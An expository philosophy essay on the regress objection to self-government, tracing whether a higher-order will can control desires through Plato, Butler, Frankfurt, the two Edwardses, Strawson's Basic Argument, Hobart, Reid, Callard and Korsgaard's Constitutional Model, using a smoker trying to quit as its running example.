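# The Regress Objection to Self-Government: Can a Higher-Order Will Control the Desires It Is Meant to Govern?

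## What it means to govern one's own desires, and why a regress threatens

Self-government, in moral philosophy and psychology, is a person's ability to act on some of their desires, hold others back and, over time, change which ones they have. People usually describe it as though one part of a person supervised the rest, with reason keeping appetite in check or the will mastering an impulse. The regress objection challenges that picture. A regress is a chain in which each answer raises the same question again, so that it runs on forever, circles back, or stops at something unexplained. According to the objection, whatever supervises a person's desires needs a motive of its own to act. Either something supervises that motive as well, or the arrangement rests on a motive that nothing supervises.

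### Plato's puzzle

In Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, Socrates says that "master of himself", a common phrase for self-control, is absurd if taken literally. Whoever is master of himself must also be subject to himself, since master and subject are the same person. Socrates resolves this by dividing the soul into a better part and a worse part. On his reading, the phrase praises someone in whom the better part controls the worse.

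Plato has a separate argument that the parts exist. The same thing cannot act in opposite ways, in the same respect and towards the same object, at the same time. Yet people who are thirsty sometimes refuse to drink. Thirst pushes them towards the drink while something else holds them back, so at least two things must be at work: appetite, and the part that calculates. (Plato adds spirit, the seat of anger, which normally sides with reason.)

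Dividing the soul removes the contradiction, because ruler and ruled are no longer the same thing, but it does not explain how the better part rules. Plato describes that part as the smaller one, facing many appetites, and it can lose. His example is Leontius, who passes executed corpses outside the walls of Athens and wants to look at them, though the wish disgusts him. He covers his face and struggles for a while, then opens his eyes wide and runs up to the bodies, cursing his eyes for wanting to see them. We still need to explain why the thirsty man holds out and Leontius gives in.

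The obvious answer is that the strongest desire wins. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, notes that Plato never says outright what settles a conflict of desires, but that the passage on thirst suggests strength always does. Reason's desire for what is best overall would then be one competitor among several, and might not be the strongest. Bobonich finds this troubling because the person seems to make no choice that effectively determines what she does. He argues that Plato returned to the problem in a later dialogue, the *Laws*, where he seems to let the person intervene in the contest. But intervening also requires a motive, and the same question arises about how strong that motive is.

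Plato also appeals to upbringing. He blames the defeat of the better part on bad breeding or bad company, and he compares the education of soldiers to dyeing. If the dye takes properly, pleasure, pain, fear and desire will not wash the right beliefs out. This would explain where the better part might get its power, but it also means that the power came from whoever educated the person.

### A smoker who wants to stop

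Ruth has smoked for ten years and wants to stop. A friend offers her a cigarette. She badly wants it, but she thinks smoking it would be a mistake.

The motivational strength of a desire is its power to bring about action. It differs from how good Ruth judges the object of the desire to be, since she can crave a cigarette intensely while thinking very little of it. Authority is the standing of a motive or principle to decide for the whole agent, which differs from the power to prevail. The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler gave the classic account of this distinction in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). An animal that follows bait into a trap acts in keeping with its nature. A man who foresees his ruin and rushes into it for a moment's pleasure also follows his strongest desire, but Butler thought this action was out of proportion to the man's nature. He held that cool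 concern for one's own good is superior in kind to a passing appetite, whichever is stronger, and he called the action unnatural when appetite wins. He also held that conscience is superior to the appetites and passions, and he called it usurpation when one of them prevails over conscience. If inward principles differed only in strength, he argued, killing one's father would fit human nature as well as an act of filial duty does, since each would flow from whatever was strongest in the person at the time, and he took that to be absurd.

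None of this makes the superior principle effective. Butler says of conscience that "had it power, as it has manifest authority, it would absolutely govern the world", but conscience plainly does not govern the world. Zöller (2010), in *Autocracy. The Psycho-Politics of Self-Rule in Plato and Kant*, quotes a joke by the German writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg about a man who called the higher and lower faculties of his soul the Upper House and the Lower House, and whose Upper House very often passed bills that the Lower House rejected.

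Ruth's desire for the cigarette is a first-order desire, a desire to do something. She also wishes that she did not want it, which is a higher-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on such desires in 1971. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as a want that some particular desire be one's will. Ruth has a second-order volition because she wants the desire to quit to be the one that moves her. "The governing part" is a looser term for whatever in the agent is meant to supervise its desires. Different theories give that role to reason, a higher-order will or a reflective self.

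The timing of control also matters. In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) distinguishes control over a desire that is active now from control over one the agent expects to have later. If Ruth turns the cigarette down at ten o'clock, when smoking it is what she most wants to do, she exercises synchronic self-control by resisting her strongest desire while she has it. If she threw her packet away after breakfast, or asked her friend not to offer, she exercised diachronic self-control by acting in advance to shape what she would later want or be able to do.

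### The objection step by step

With these terms the objection can take the form of a numbered argument.

1. To govern a desire, the governing part has to do something about it, such as blocking it, weakening it or letting it lead to action.
2. It does this only if some motive moves the agent to do it, and only if that motive is strong enough to prevail.
3. Either something in the agent governs that motive in turn, or nothing does.
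4. If nothing does, the agent's control rests on a motive that the agent does not govern.
5. If something does, then steps 1 and 2 apply again. There must be a further motive behind it, and step 3 raises the same question about that one.
6. The chain cannot go on forever, and it cannot hold itself up by circling back.
7. So all control over desires rests, in the end, on some motive that the agent does not govern.

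Step 2 is appealing because of a principle that Sripada discusses under the name "Law of Desire". According to this law, a person who most wants to do something, and believes she is free to do it, will do it if she does anything intentionally. Given that law, it seems Ruth can deliberately refuse the cigarette only if she most wants to refuse it.

The conclusion does not by itself imply that nobody governs their own desires. That requires the further premise that control resting on an ungoverned motive does not count as self-government. A defender of self-government could accept step 7 and dispute that premise.

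### Origin, authority and strength

There are three different things to ask about the motive that does the governing, and each produces a regress of its own.

The origin regress arises from the demand that the self must have shaped whatever shaped it. Ruth wants to quit because her parents taught her to look after her health, and she did not choose her parents or what they taught her. If we keep tracing the causes of her desire, we soon reach events from before she was born.

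The authority regress is the demand that whatever endorses a desire must itself be endorsed. Ruth sides with her wish to quit and against her craving, but siding with that wish is another of her attitudes, and someone could ask why that attitude should count as her own position. A set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes gives the example of a higher-order desire produced by a microchip or a hypnotist. Appealing to a still higher-order desire does not help, since the same doubt applies to it.

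The strength regress arises if every act of self-control requires a strong enough motive, and that motive must itself come from an earlier act of self-control. Ruth needs resolve to refuse the cigarette, and if she does not have enough, building up more also takes resolve.

The strength, authority and origin of a higher-order desire raise separate questions that are easy to confuse, and answering one may leave the others open. Suppose a hypnotist gives Ruth an aversion to tobacco that easily overcomes her craving. She now has the strength to quit, but it is still an open question whether the aversion represents her own will. Or suppose she fully endorses her wish to quit. That may settle the question of authority, but she may still smoke. Even if Ruth had designed her own character from nothing, which would answer the question of origin, her craving could still be stronger than the resolve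 she had given herself.

A desire can also have authority even if we did not freely adopt it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that such a desire might still count as truly ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires. On that view, Ruth's concern for her health could come entirely from her parents and still be her own.

### When a regress is vicious and when it is harmless

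Some regresses are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, which has its own successor, and hardly anyone objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares this with a regress of the same structure, in which every event has an earlier event as its cause. The second regress is worrying because there is good evidence that the past is finite, while nobody has a reason to think that the natural numbers are. By that test, Ruth cannot appeal to an endless chain, because she has lived for a limited number of years and made a limited number of efforts, and it is doubtful that she has any desires of the hundredth order.

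Even without that limit, an endless chain might fail to explain what it should. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne has gained a bag of sugar and nobody has lost one, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. Some philosophers reply that nothing is wrong with any single link, because each person has the sugar on loan from the next. Ricki Bliss, who works on regresses of existence, thinks that such a chain is harmless if the question is only about each member, but vicious if the question is why the chain has any of the stuff in it at all. The regress objection raises the second kind of question, because it concerns how an agent comes to have any control over its desires.

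The encyclopedia borrows a distinction from Bob Hale that helps locate the source of the regress. An explanation is transmissive if whatever does the explaining must itself have the feature in question, and its having that feature is part of the explanation. Lending sugar is similar, since one can only lend sugar that one has. All three regresses make an assumption of this kind, roughly that a motive must be under control to exert control. As the definitions above show, the self's shaper must be self-shaped, the endorser must be endorsed, and the strength behind control must come from control. Without this assumption, the chain may be harmless. If Ruth's resolve beats the craving simply because it is strong, that explains her control wherever the strength came from, and whether or not she also governs her resolve. But her control then depends on a strength that she may just happen to have.

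A chain can also close into a circle. This seems hopeless as an account of strength, because Ruth's resolve cannot get its force from her self-discipline if her self-discipline gets its force from the same resolve. But it may work for authority. In the theory of knowledge, Laurence BonJour held that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of belief, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to such a system. Similarly, Ruth's wish to quit might have authority because it fits with most of what she cares about, without one desire passing authority to the next.

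The remaining option is to stop the regress. Aristotle argued that if people wanted everything for the sake of something else, all desire would be futile, so they must want something for its own sake. Stopping in this way is justified when there is a reason why the question no longer arises at that point. Such a reason is essential in Ruth's case, because her craving is also an ungoverned motive, and one has to explain why her resolve may go ungoverned when her craving may not.

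It also matters how strong the earliest motive has to be. Throwing the packet away after breakfast takes some motive, as refusing the cigarette at night does, but the craving is weak in the morning, so a small motive may be enough. If each earlier step in a chain of efforts needs less strength, the chain could begin with a step that takes no self-control at all. This would not resolve the origin regress, but such a beginning would be much less mysterious than a great effort with no explanation.

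No single test covers all these cases. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that some are objectionable only because they multiply entities for too little gain. A second supervisor added only to keep the first in order would be a fair example.

### Which view answers which form

Hard determinists argue that the origin regress has no answer. Paul Edwards gives the example of two compulsives, only one of whom has the energy to undertake a cure. Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Plato's account of five constitutions of city and soul, replies mainly to the authority regress, and she rejects the picture of competing forces that makes step 2 attractive. Frankfurt and others who hold hierarchical views also reply to the authority regress, by looking for a point where the series of higher-order desires can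 stop. Sripada and others who hold divided-mind views respond to the strength regress by denying that the strongest desire must always win. Defenders of bargaining views also respond to the strength regress, but they do without a ruling part and explain self-control as the result of bargaining among a person's competing interests.

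## The hard determinist view: the first effort is not of one's own making

Ruth's wish to stop smoking has causes that go back to before she was born, and some philosophers think she could therefore never deserve credit for stopping. William James called them hard determinists. A determinist holds that every event, including every human choice, has a cause. Many hard determinists conclude that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. Soft determinists, now usually called compatibilists, think people can still be free and morally responsible.

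Paul Edwards (1958), in *Hard and Soft Determinism*, defended the hard view at a time when, by his account, hardly anybody had a good word for it. He starts from the soft determinists' view that free actions have causes, just as unfree ones do, but causes of a different kind. On this view, someone who acts unimpeded on her own rational desires is free. A kleptomaniac who steals something he has no use for is not, and neither is someone acting on a posthypnotic suggestion.

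### Mill's claim and the two compulsives

John Stuart Mill, a soft determinist, extended this account from actions to character. According to Paul Edwards, Mill believed that a person's desire to become more virtuous sometimes influences his actions and, with suitable training and effort, can change his character. Edwards gives the modern example of a man who intensely wants to be famous but also wants to become a happier and more lovable person who does not much care about fame. The man knows of a therapy that produces such changes. If he has enough money, energy and courage, and a few other conditions hold, his desire to change may lead to a major change in his character. Since people can partly form their own characters in this way, Mill thought that we may, within limits, morally judge their characters as well as their actions.

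Paul Edwards accepts that people's desires and efforts make a difference to what happens. Some hard determinists wrote as if they did not. Holbach, for instance, compared a man who thinks himself free to a fly on the pole of a heavy carriage, congratulating itself on the steering. Edwards considers such remarks temporary lapses because, in his view, no hard determinist really denied that desires and efforts have effects. He objects that soft determinists trace an action back to a desire and then stop, when they should also ask where the desire came from.

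He makes the point with two compulsive patients, A and B, who both suffer intensely from their neuroses. A therapy could materially change their characters, but undertaking it takes a great deal of energy and courage. A has enough of both to go through the therapy, and he changes in the way he wanted. B lacks them and becomes more and more compulsive and miserable.

Paul Edwards concedes that A helped to form his own later character, but denies that A made his own starting point. When A began, he already had the desire to change, the energy and the courage. A may have built up some of these through earlier efforts, but "there must have been a first effort", and that effort came from factors that A did not make.

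This much is hard to deny, since A, like Ruth, has made only a limited number of efforts, and the first cannot have come from an earlier one. The argument would work just as well without B. Even if everybody had A's courage, A would not have created his own, though we might be less inclined to notice. Including B also introduces a question of strength, because he lacks the power to begin, though he might still work up to the therapy in smaller steps.

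The move from here to moral responsibility is more doubtful. Paul Edwards borrows a distinction from the philosopher C. A. Campbell between two standards people use to judge responsibility. By the unreflective standard, an agent is responsible if nobody forced him and he acted from his own unimpeded rational desire. The reflective standard, as Edwards states it, also requires that he originally chose the character expressed in his desires and efforts. No one meets that requirement. Campbell thought that the two standards belonged to different kinds of people, but Edwards thinks that most people use both. They apply the unreflective one when they are angry, and the reflective one when they are calm and someone has vividly reminded them how the offender came to be as he is. The lawyer Clarence Darrow used to tell juries that they would be in the dock themselves if they had had the accused's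 upbringing or heredity. According to Edwards, he nearly always persuaded them.

Paul Edwards then argues that only the reflective standard is properly moral, because a moral judgment must be impersonal and survive calm reflection. But many people who are calm and know all about an offender's childhood still blame him for what he did knowingly and under no compulsion. If they are not confused, calmness does not favour one standard over the other. Darrow's juries are also weak evidence, since jurors hearing a plea for mercy may not be judging dispassionately. In a note of December 1957, Edwards admitted that he had stated his position bluntly and without the necessary qualifications.

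### Jonathan Edwards and the will that chooses its own choices

Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758), a Congregational minister and Calvinist theologian in colonial New England, described a similar regress two centuries before Paul Edwards, who taught philosophy at New York University. Paul Edwards names Jonathan first among the thinkers whom James would have counted as hard determinists, but by Paul Edwards's own definitions Jonathan was a soft determinist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jonathan Edwards* (2002) explains that he thought necessity consistent with responsibility, praise and blame. He argued that God and Christ deserve the highest praise even though they necessarily act for the best.

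In *Freedom of the Will* (1754), Jonathan Edwards argues against the Arminians, who disagreed with the Calvinists about the will. On his account, they held that a will is free only if it determines its own acts, with no prior cause outside it. Edwards replies that a person governs her hands and feet by choosing to move them. If the will governs its own choices in the same way, then every free choice comes from an earlier free choice. In a series of any length, if the first choice is free, then an earlier choice produced it, so it was not the first. If it is not free, then none of the choices that depend on it are free either.

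Jonathan Edwards considers three ways an Arminian might escape the regress. The first is that the power of willing produces the choice directly, without any earlier act. Edwards answers that exercising this power is already an act of will, so the earlier act is still there. The second is that the act that determines the choice happens at the same moment and comes before it only in the order of explanation. But a cause is distinct from its effect even when the two are simultaneous, and the series still needs a first member. The third is that the determining and the choosing are a single act. In that case, calling the choice self-determined means only that the person made it, which doesn't explain why she made that one.

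The remaining possibility is that the choice has no cause at all. Jonathan Edwards thought this would rule out responsibility, because the choice would then be an accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that such accidents could no more make a person better or worse than a tree becomes better because nightingales happen to land on it, or a rock more vicious because rattlesnakes crawl over it.

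His own answer is that the strongest motive determines the will. By a motive he means everything that moves a person to choose, taken together. Its strength is its tendency to move her, which depends on the thing she is considering, how intensely she views it and her state of mind. His example is a drunkard with liquor in front of him. The man may expect the drink to make him miserable, and may think the misery will be worse than going without. But he is deciding whether to drink now, and if he drinks, then drinking now appeared more agreeable to him than not drinking.

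Jonathan Edwards's view of choice is an ancestor of the "Law of Desire" that made step 2 of the regress objection attractive. Edwards treats a choice as a prevailing inclination, and he grants that appearing most agreeable to someone and being preferred by her are scarcely distinct. On that reading, Ruth follows her strongest motive whatever she does with the cigarette. How much this tells us depends on how we measure strength. Thomas Reid objected to theories of this kind. According to Yeomans (2006), in *Thomas Reid and Some Regress Arguments*, Reid thought that talk of the strongest motive was empty unless we could identify it without looking at which motive the person acted on.

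Determinists can accept the point by distinguishing two senses of "strength", as Hobart (1934) does in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*. A desire's strength can mean how strong it feels before the person decides, or its ultimate tendency to prevail. People often resist desires that are very strong in the first sense. Hobart calls it a contradiction in terms to will against a desire while it is strongest in the second sense. Philosophers still dispute the separate question of whether Ruth could act against a desire that is strongest by some independent measure. The regress of choices does not depend on the answer. It is an objection to a will that is the source of all its own acts, whatever law determines which motives win.

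A more modest kind of self-government remains possible. Jonathan Edwards thinks it makes no sense to say that a man now wills against what he now wills, but he sees no contradiction in a man's wanting and trying today to prevent a choice he would otherwise make tomorrow. Such attempts can succeed quite easily against a passing temptation but often fail against a fixed habit, and Edwards describes the man bound by habit as living in a miserable slavery. He sees no conflict between this diachronic self-control and his determinism.

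### Strawson's Basic Argument

An Arminian could avoid Jonathan Edwards's objection by giving up the claim that free choices come from earlier choices. Galen Strawson's version, which he calls the Basic Argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), rules out this reply because it concerns the character from which a person chooses. Slightly shortened, the argument runs as follows:

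1. The actions that matter here are those people perform for a reason, as opposed to reflexes and mindless habits.
2. What someone does for a reason is a function of how she is, mentally speaking.
3. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in certain respects.
4. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously and explicitly chosen to be that way, and must have succeeded in making herself so.
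5. She can make such a choice only if she already has some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values and ideals.
6. To be truly responsible for how she is through having chosen it, she must be truly responsible for having P1.
7. So she must have chosen P1, again consciously and for reasons.
8. To do that, she must already have had further principles, P2, by which she chose P1.
9. And so on. True self-determination would require her to complete an infinite series of such choices, which is impossible.
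10. So true moral responsibility, which requires true self-determination, is impossible too.

The most important addition is that the argument no longer depends on determinism. Paul Edwards's conclusion depends on the claim that A's first effort had causes outside A. Suppose instead that A's courage depended on an undetermined event in his brain. He would have contributed no more to having it than if outside causes had produced it. Strawson raises this objection against Robert Kane, who holds that people make themselves through hard choices, typically between duty and desire, in which the outcome of their effort is partly undetermined. If such an effort improves my character, Strawson asks, "why am I not merely lucky?"

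Strawson also makes the demand on the self more exact by requiring that a person have chosen, in light of her values, to be the way she is. Having caused herself to be that way would not be enough, since people do that by accident all the time. She would also have to have chosen those values in the same way.

In *The Bounds of Freedom*, his chapter for a handbook on free will, Strawson says that a person can try to change the way heredity and experience have made her, and can succeed. But the changes she aims at, the steps she takes and how far she gets all depend on what heredity and experience had already made of her. The same is true of any further changes that become possible only after the early ones. In the 1994 paper, Strawson traces a person's deliberate attempts to shape herself back to the first, and argues that she made that attempt, and made it the way she did, because of factors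 for which she was not responsible. This generalizes Paul Edwards's point about the first effort. Strawson's argument still allows that A's therapy is a real case of self-change.

The argument also applies to the suggestion that A himself stands apart from the character and motives he did not create, considers what they recommend, and decides. Strawson replies that this separate self must also decide as it does because of the way it is, or else partly by chance. If A's responsibility is to come from the separate self, that self must be responsible for its own nature, and the regress begins again, however independent of A's desires the self may be.

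The argument rules out a very strong kind of responsibility, which Strawson explains with the story of heaven and hell. If people have this kind of responsibility, then it at least makes sense to suppose that it could be just to punish some of them with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. One need not believe the story to understand the idea, and Strawson thinks that many atheists have believed in such responsibility.

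The argument depends on step 3. Strawson supports it mainly by appealing to what people already believe. He quotes Kant, who wrote that man must make or have made himself into whatever he morally becomes, and he reports that only two of his students in fifteen years had rejected the argument. But he also describes experiences that suggest the opposite. In one, you are about to enter a shop to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note, and someone on the steps is collecting for Oxfam. It seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you, even if you accept the Basic Argument. Strawson thinks this conviction is very powerful but mistaken. Others have taken it, or something like it, as a reason to reject step 3.

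### Hobart: no self behind the character

R. E. Hobart, a pseudonym of the American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller, thinks people worry about who made their character because they imagine themselves standing behind it. He tells of a German pastor who took his villagers to see the first locomotive and explained how all its parts worked. They nodded eagerly and then asked, "there's a horse inside, isn't there?" Hobart thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they place a second self inside the person to do the deciding. This inner self would have to decide either by its own preferences or for no reason, so adding it does not help.

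On Hobart's account, the moral self is the wishing self. A's wish to get well and his courage are part of A, and without them and the rest of his character there would be no A. Hobart grants that nobody creates his original character. "He did not make his character; no, but he made his acts", he writes, and he thinks that people blame a man only for the acts. Hobart also thinks that creating one's own original character, as the hard determinist requires, would be useless. If we praised a being for creating its character well, we would be crediting it with an even earlier good character, so the created one would not have been original.

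Hobart also replies directly to the backward search for a first effort. Suppose a man is braver at thirty because of efforts he began at twenty. By the hard determinist's reasoning, all the credit would belong to the man at twenty, or to a still earlier self if he had already worked on his character by then. Hobart calls this a misconception. We can describe the man truly at each stage, and when we say his character has improved, we mean that he deserves more praise now than before.

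In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick doubts that the freedom to choose all of one's values would do anyone any good. A self with that freedom would have to begin with no values, so it would have no basis for choosing anything and no tendency to choose well. Klemick prefers a modest kind of self-shaping, in which desires lead to actions that then deepen or weaken those desires. When he considers the interests and values that matter most to him, he finds that his own actions helped make each of them important.

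These replies succeed against the idea that A is a victim of his own character. They are less successful against Strawson, because Hobart analyses praise and blame as descriptions of a person, made with approval or disapproval. If that is all they are, A's courage earns him praise wherever it came from. But Strawson is asking whether it could be ultimately just to reward A and punish someone else, and Hobart concedes much here. He does not accept that wrongdoers should suffer simply because it is fitting, and he justifies punishment by what it achieves, such as restitution and the prevention of further harm. Although he says he means free will in the most absolute sense that moral life requires, he does not defend the kind of desert that would make heaven and hell just.

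The hypnotist case raises a second difficulty, because Hobart's description of A as courageous would be just as accurate if A owed his courage to hypnosis. Hobart could reply that where a trait came from "is another question", as he says of good character in general. That may be right, but then something more is needed to explain which traits count as the person's own.

### Reid: fixed purposes and the power behind them

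Thomas Reid, unlike Hobart, rejected determinism. He thought that the people who govern themselves best do so through what he called general fixed purposes, which are long-term decisions to follow some course or rule, such as entering a profession or acting justly. Yeomans explains that someone who has resolved to be honest does not need to struggle over whether to lie each time a lie would be convenient, because she can act on the decision she has already made. Temptation works by getting her to reconsider that decision. On Reid's view, to have a virtue is to have formed a purpose of this kind.

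Fixed purposes offer a persuasive account of how Ruth might hold out for a year, and they stop one regress, because a standing decision does not need a fresh decision behind every act. They do not stop the regress about where decisions come from. Yeomans notes that fixed purposes seem only to push the question back one level, since we now want to know how the person formed them and whether she did so freely. Reid ends this regress with the agent's own power over her will. He held that a choice must have a cause, but that the cause can be the person herself rather than an earlier choice or a motive. When people say that whatever is in our power depends on the will, he argued, they tacitly leave out the will itself, just as people who say that all things depend on God leave out God.

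Yeomans uses this view to attack step 2 of the Basic Argument. Strawson takes an action to be a function of the agent's reasons. Reid compared motives to advice, or to lawyers arguing before a judge, who can hear good arguments without being forced to a verdict. He also pointed to cases in which someone has two equally good ways of reaching an end and picks one. If I pay with one coin rather than another, no reason of mine explains why I picked that coin, yet the act is mine and isn't mysterious.

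The coin is a poor model for A, though. We want to explain why one man faced a frightening treatment and another did not. If we say that A exercised his power in favour of treatment, we can ask why he did so. Perhaps something about A accounts for it, and then Strawson's reply to the separate self applies. If nothing does, it is unclear why A should get credit for the outcome. Yeomans says that Reid's model cannot always explain why an agent chose one thing over another, and he counts this as healthy realism about the limits of explanation. That position is coherent, but to hold it we must accept the agent's power as a stopping point without explaining why he exercises it one way. Reid also thought that people need education and support to develop the rational capacities that free action requires, which brings heredity and upbringing back into the explanation.

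### Hartman: luck in who one is

Constitutive luck is luck that affects a person's traits and dispositions, such as A's courage. Robert Hartman, in a 2018 paper on constitutive moral luck and Strawson's argument, accepts that such luck is everywhere but denies that it rules out responsibility. He first objects to the support for step 3. People are drawn to the principle that nobody deserves praise or blame for what was never in her control, but they also praise kind acts and blame cruel ones without supposing that anybody created her own kindness or cruelty. If common sense supports both positions, Strawson cannot establish the requirement by appealing to it.

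The hard determinists' own writings support his view. Paul Edwards thinks that the same people use both standards of responsibility. Strawson says that ordinary thought has a powerful tendency to hold people truly responsible, even if they did not determine their own characters, simply because they are aware of themselves as agents facing a choice. He considers this tendency an error, but he needs a reason other than the existence of the opposite tendency.

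Hartman also argues that the requirement of self-creation is too demanding for Strawson's purpose. Either it is not a plausible condition on true responsibility, or it is a condition on a kind of responsibility that we never had reason to think we possessed. Strawson can answer the second half, since Kant and others did claim to possess it. Hartman's first objection, about luck, seems to me stronger, but it does not settle the dispute. If intuitions about luck conflict, step 3 loses some support but is not shown to be false, and someone who feels that B's position is unfair can still feel that way.

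### Callard: growing toward values one does not yet have

Steps 5 to 8 assume that when a person makes herself into someone new, she chooses on the basis of her earlier values. It then seems that either her new values follow from the old ones, and she has only worked out what she already cared about, or they do not, and she has no reason to adopt them. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a kind of change that fits neither option. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student may need small bribes to stay awake through a symphony, but she is not taking the class just for the bribes or for a good mark. She has a dim sense that the music has a value she cannot yet appreciate, and she expects to see the point of her efforts properly only if they succeed.

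Callard concludes that the earlier self need not create the later one. The student treats her present reasons as provisional and expects the person she is trying to become to understand better what is worth caring about, rather than designing that person to a standard she already has. The change is still her own work, because she listens, practises and corrects her own mistakes.

This suits A rather well. Someone who has been compulsive for most of his life probably has only a vague idea of living otherwise, and may learn during the therapy what he wanted from it. Callard shows how A's later character can be his achievement even though he had no finished plan for it beforehand. This weakens step 4, on which a person can be responsible for a character only by consciously and explicitly choosing it. She does not explain why A had the first dim attraction, or the stamina to follow it up, when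 B did not. B might aspire to be well just as sincerely. Strawson would say that the difference between them is luck, and Callard's account does not require her to deny it.

### What A can still do

People's efforts can matter even if nobody has ultimate responsibility. Having causes of its own does not make Ruth's effort to refuse the cigarette any less effective. The physicist Arthur Eddington wondered what significance there could be in his struggle over whether to give up smoking if physical laws had already determined that he would have a pipe and tobacco at his lips the next day. Hobart replied that this confuses determinism with fatalism. Fatalism holds that tomorrow will be the same however hard the smoker struggles, whereas determinism holds that the struggle is one of the causes of what happens tomorrow.

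Hard determinists can say the same, and they still distinguish people who control themselves from people who do not. John Hospers, whose paper largely agrees with Paul Edwards's, suggests a test. Suppose a man washes his hands constantly and says he is afraid of germs, and we convince him, on the best medical authority, that his fear is groundless. If he then stops, he was acting responsibly in an ordinary sense, and if he goes on washing, he was not. Hospers draws distinctions of this sort before he raises the deeper sense in which nobody is responsible for anything. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson also agrees that there is an important way of understanding responsibility in which people are fully responsible for their actions, even though they are not ultimately responsible for how they are.

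So the origin regress supports the last step of the regress objection, but not the further premise that control resting on an ungoverned motive fails to be self-government. A wanted to change, acted on that want against considerable resistance, and changed in the way he intended. All of this is true even though he did not create his own courage.

B is harder to judge, and writers who agree about causes disagree about whether he has control. Hospers would probably class B with the hand washer, as someone whose behaviour reasons cannot change. Jonathan Edwards would object to the word "cannot". He denies that a drunkard is unable to keep the cup from his mouth, because the man would do so if he willed it and lacks only the will. The origin regress cannot settle this disagreement, because neither patient made his own starting point. Whatever makes A the self-controlled one must therefore lie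 in how his motives work now, and in what entitles some of them to count as his own decision.

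## Korsgaard's view: reason rules by authority, not by force

Paul Edwards's patient A did not create the courage he started with, but A himself decided to have the therapy. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who defends a form of Kant's ethics, tries to explain what makes such a decision belong to the whole person rather than to some force inside him. She argues that reason has the job of deciding, much as a parliament or a court does, and that it can hold this job without being the strongest motive. She returned to the argument in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009).

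### The Combat Model

The article, which also appeared in Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022), starts from a picture that David Hume described in the eighteenth century. In this picture, reason and passion are two forces in the soul, each supplying its own motives, and a virtuous person follows reason. Korsgaard calls this the Combat Model. Hume objected that reason is not a force, so there is no combat. Korsgaard thinks he should first have asked whether the model allows for a person who acts.

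Korsgaard asks how a person's actions would differ from blushes or spasms if they were simply the outcome of a contest between reason and passion. She allows that we sometimes explain what someone did by saying that one passion was stronger than another. But she doubts that reason differs from passion in the way that one passion differs from another.

Suppose instead that the person chooses between the two forces, reason and passion. This gives her a role again, but no basis for choosing. She might compare their merits, like the philosophers Hume had in mind, who called reason divine and passion blind. But comparing merits is reasoning, so she would already have sided with reason, and it is hard to see how she could ever choose passion. Hobart made a similar complaint about the second self that philosophers place behind a person's character.

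The Combat Model also makes good and bad actions oddly alike, because it implies that reason overcomes a person who acts well just as passion overcomes a person who acts badly. Ruth, the smoker who wants to stop, would be as much a bystander when she refuses a cigarette as when she smokes one.

### Desire proposes and reason decides

Korsgaard's alternative is the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. Plato's city has rulers who make law and policy, auxiliaries who act as soldiers and police, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who supply what everyone needs. Reason, spirit and appetite hold the corresponding places in the soul. Korsgaard matches them to three parts of a deliberate action. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. (That reason decides is shorthand for saying that the person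 decides by reflecting.)

The comparison of the soul with a city and the idea of civil war within it come from Plato. Korsgaard named the two models and devised the three-step scheme, though she bases the scheme on Plato's remark that the soul of someone with an appetite assents to it as if answering a question. On this reading, reason is at work even when there is no conflict, because a thirsty man who drinks has assented to his thirst. Ruth's craving, however strong, is still a request for a cigarette.

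Korsgaard explains the authority of the answer by analogy with political procedures. If a jury acquits a defendant, the acquittal stands even if new evidence of guilt turns up, because its authority comes from the procedure, not from its being correct. People need such procedures, she argues, because without them a group cannot act as a group, and some members can only tyrannise over the others. A Spartan's attack on an Athenian is an act of war by Sparta only if the attacker is a soldier directed by Sparta's rulers. Similarly, what Ruth's body does is her action only if it comes about through her constitution.

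This is why Korsgaard does not say that the real Ruth is her reason. In the section "Kant and the Constitutional Model" of her 2009 book, she rejects the despotism of reason, in which one part of a person rules the rest. In her view, a person should follow reason because he identifies with his constitution as a whole, and "his constitution says that reason should rule".

Korsgaard finds the same structure in Kant. An inclination is a proposal to do some act for the sake of a pleasant end. If pleasure were already a law for the person, they would act on the proposal at once. But a free will has no law except one that it gives itself, so the person has to ask whether they could will their maxim, the plan of doing this act for that end, as a universal law. The categorical imperative requires them to act only on maxims that pass this test.

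### Why action requires a unified agent

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replies to Derek Parfit, who argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She gives practical reasons for thinking of oneself as one agent. She imagines a person whose two brain halves disagree about what to do and send separate orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body try to do different things, and neither half gets its way. Since the person has to act and has only one body, the halves must come to some agreement. Korsgaard compares them to people who share a territory and need to form a state.

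Her other reason concerns what deliberation is like. When Ruth considers whether to smoke, she thinks of herself as something over and above her desires that chooses between them. Korsgaard grants that the strongest desire may in fact win whenever people choose, "but that is not the way you think of it when you deliberate." A person may even treat the strength of a desire as a reason to satisfy it. If Ruth decides to smoke because her craving is so strong that she can't work, she has acted on a principle about strong cravings rather than simply being overcome by one.

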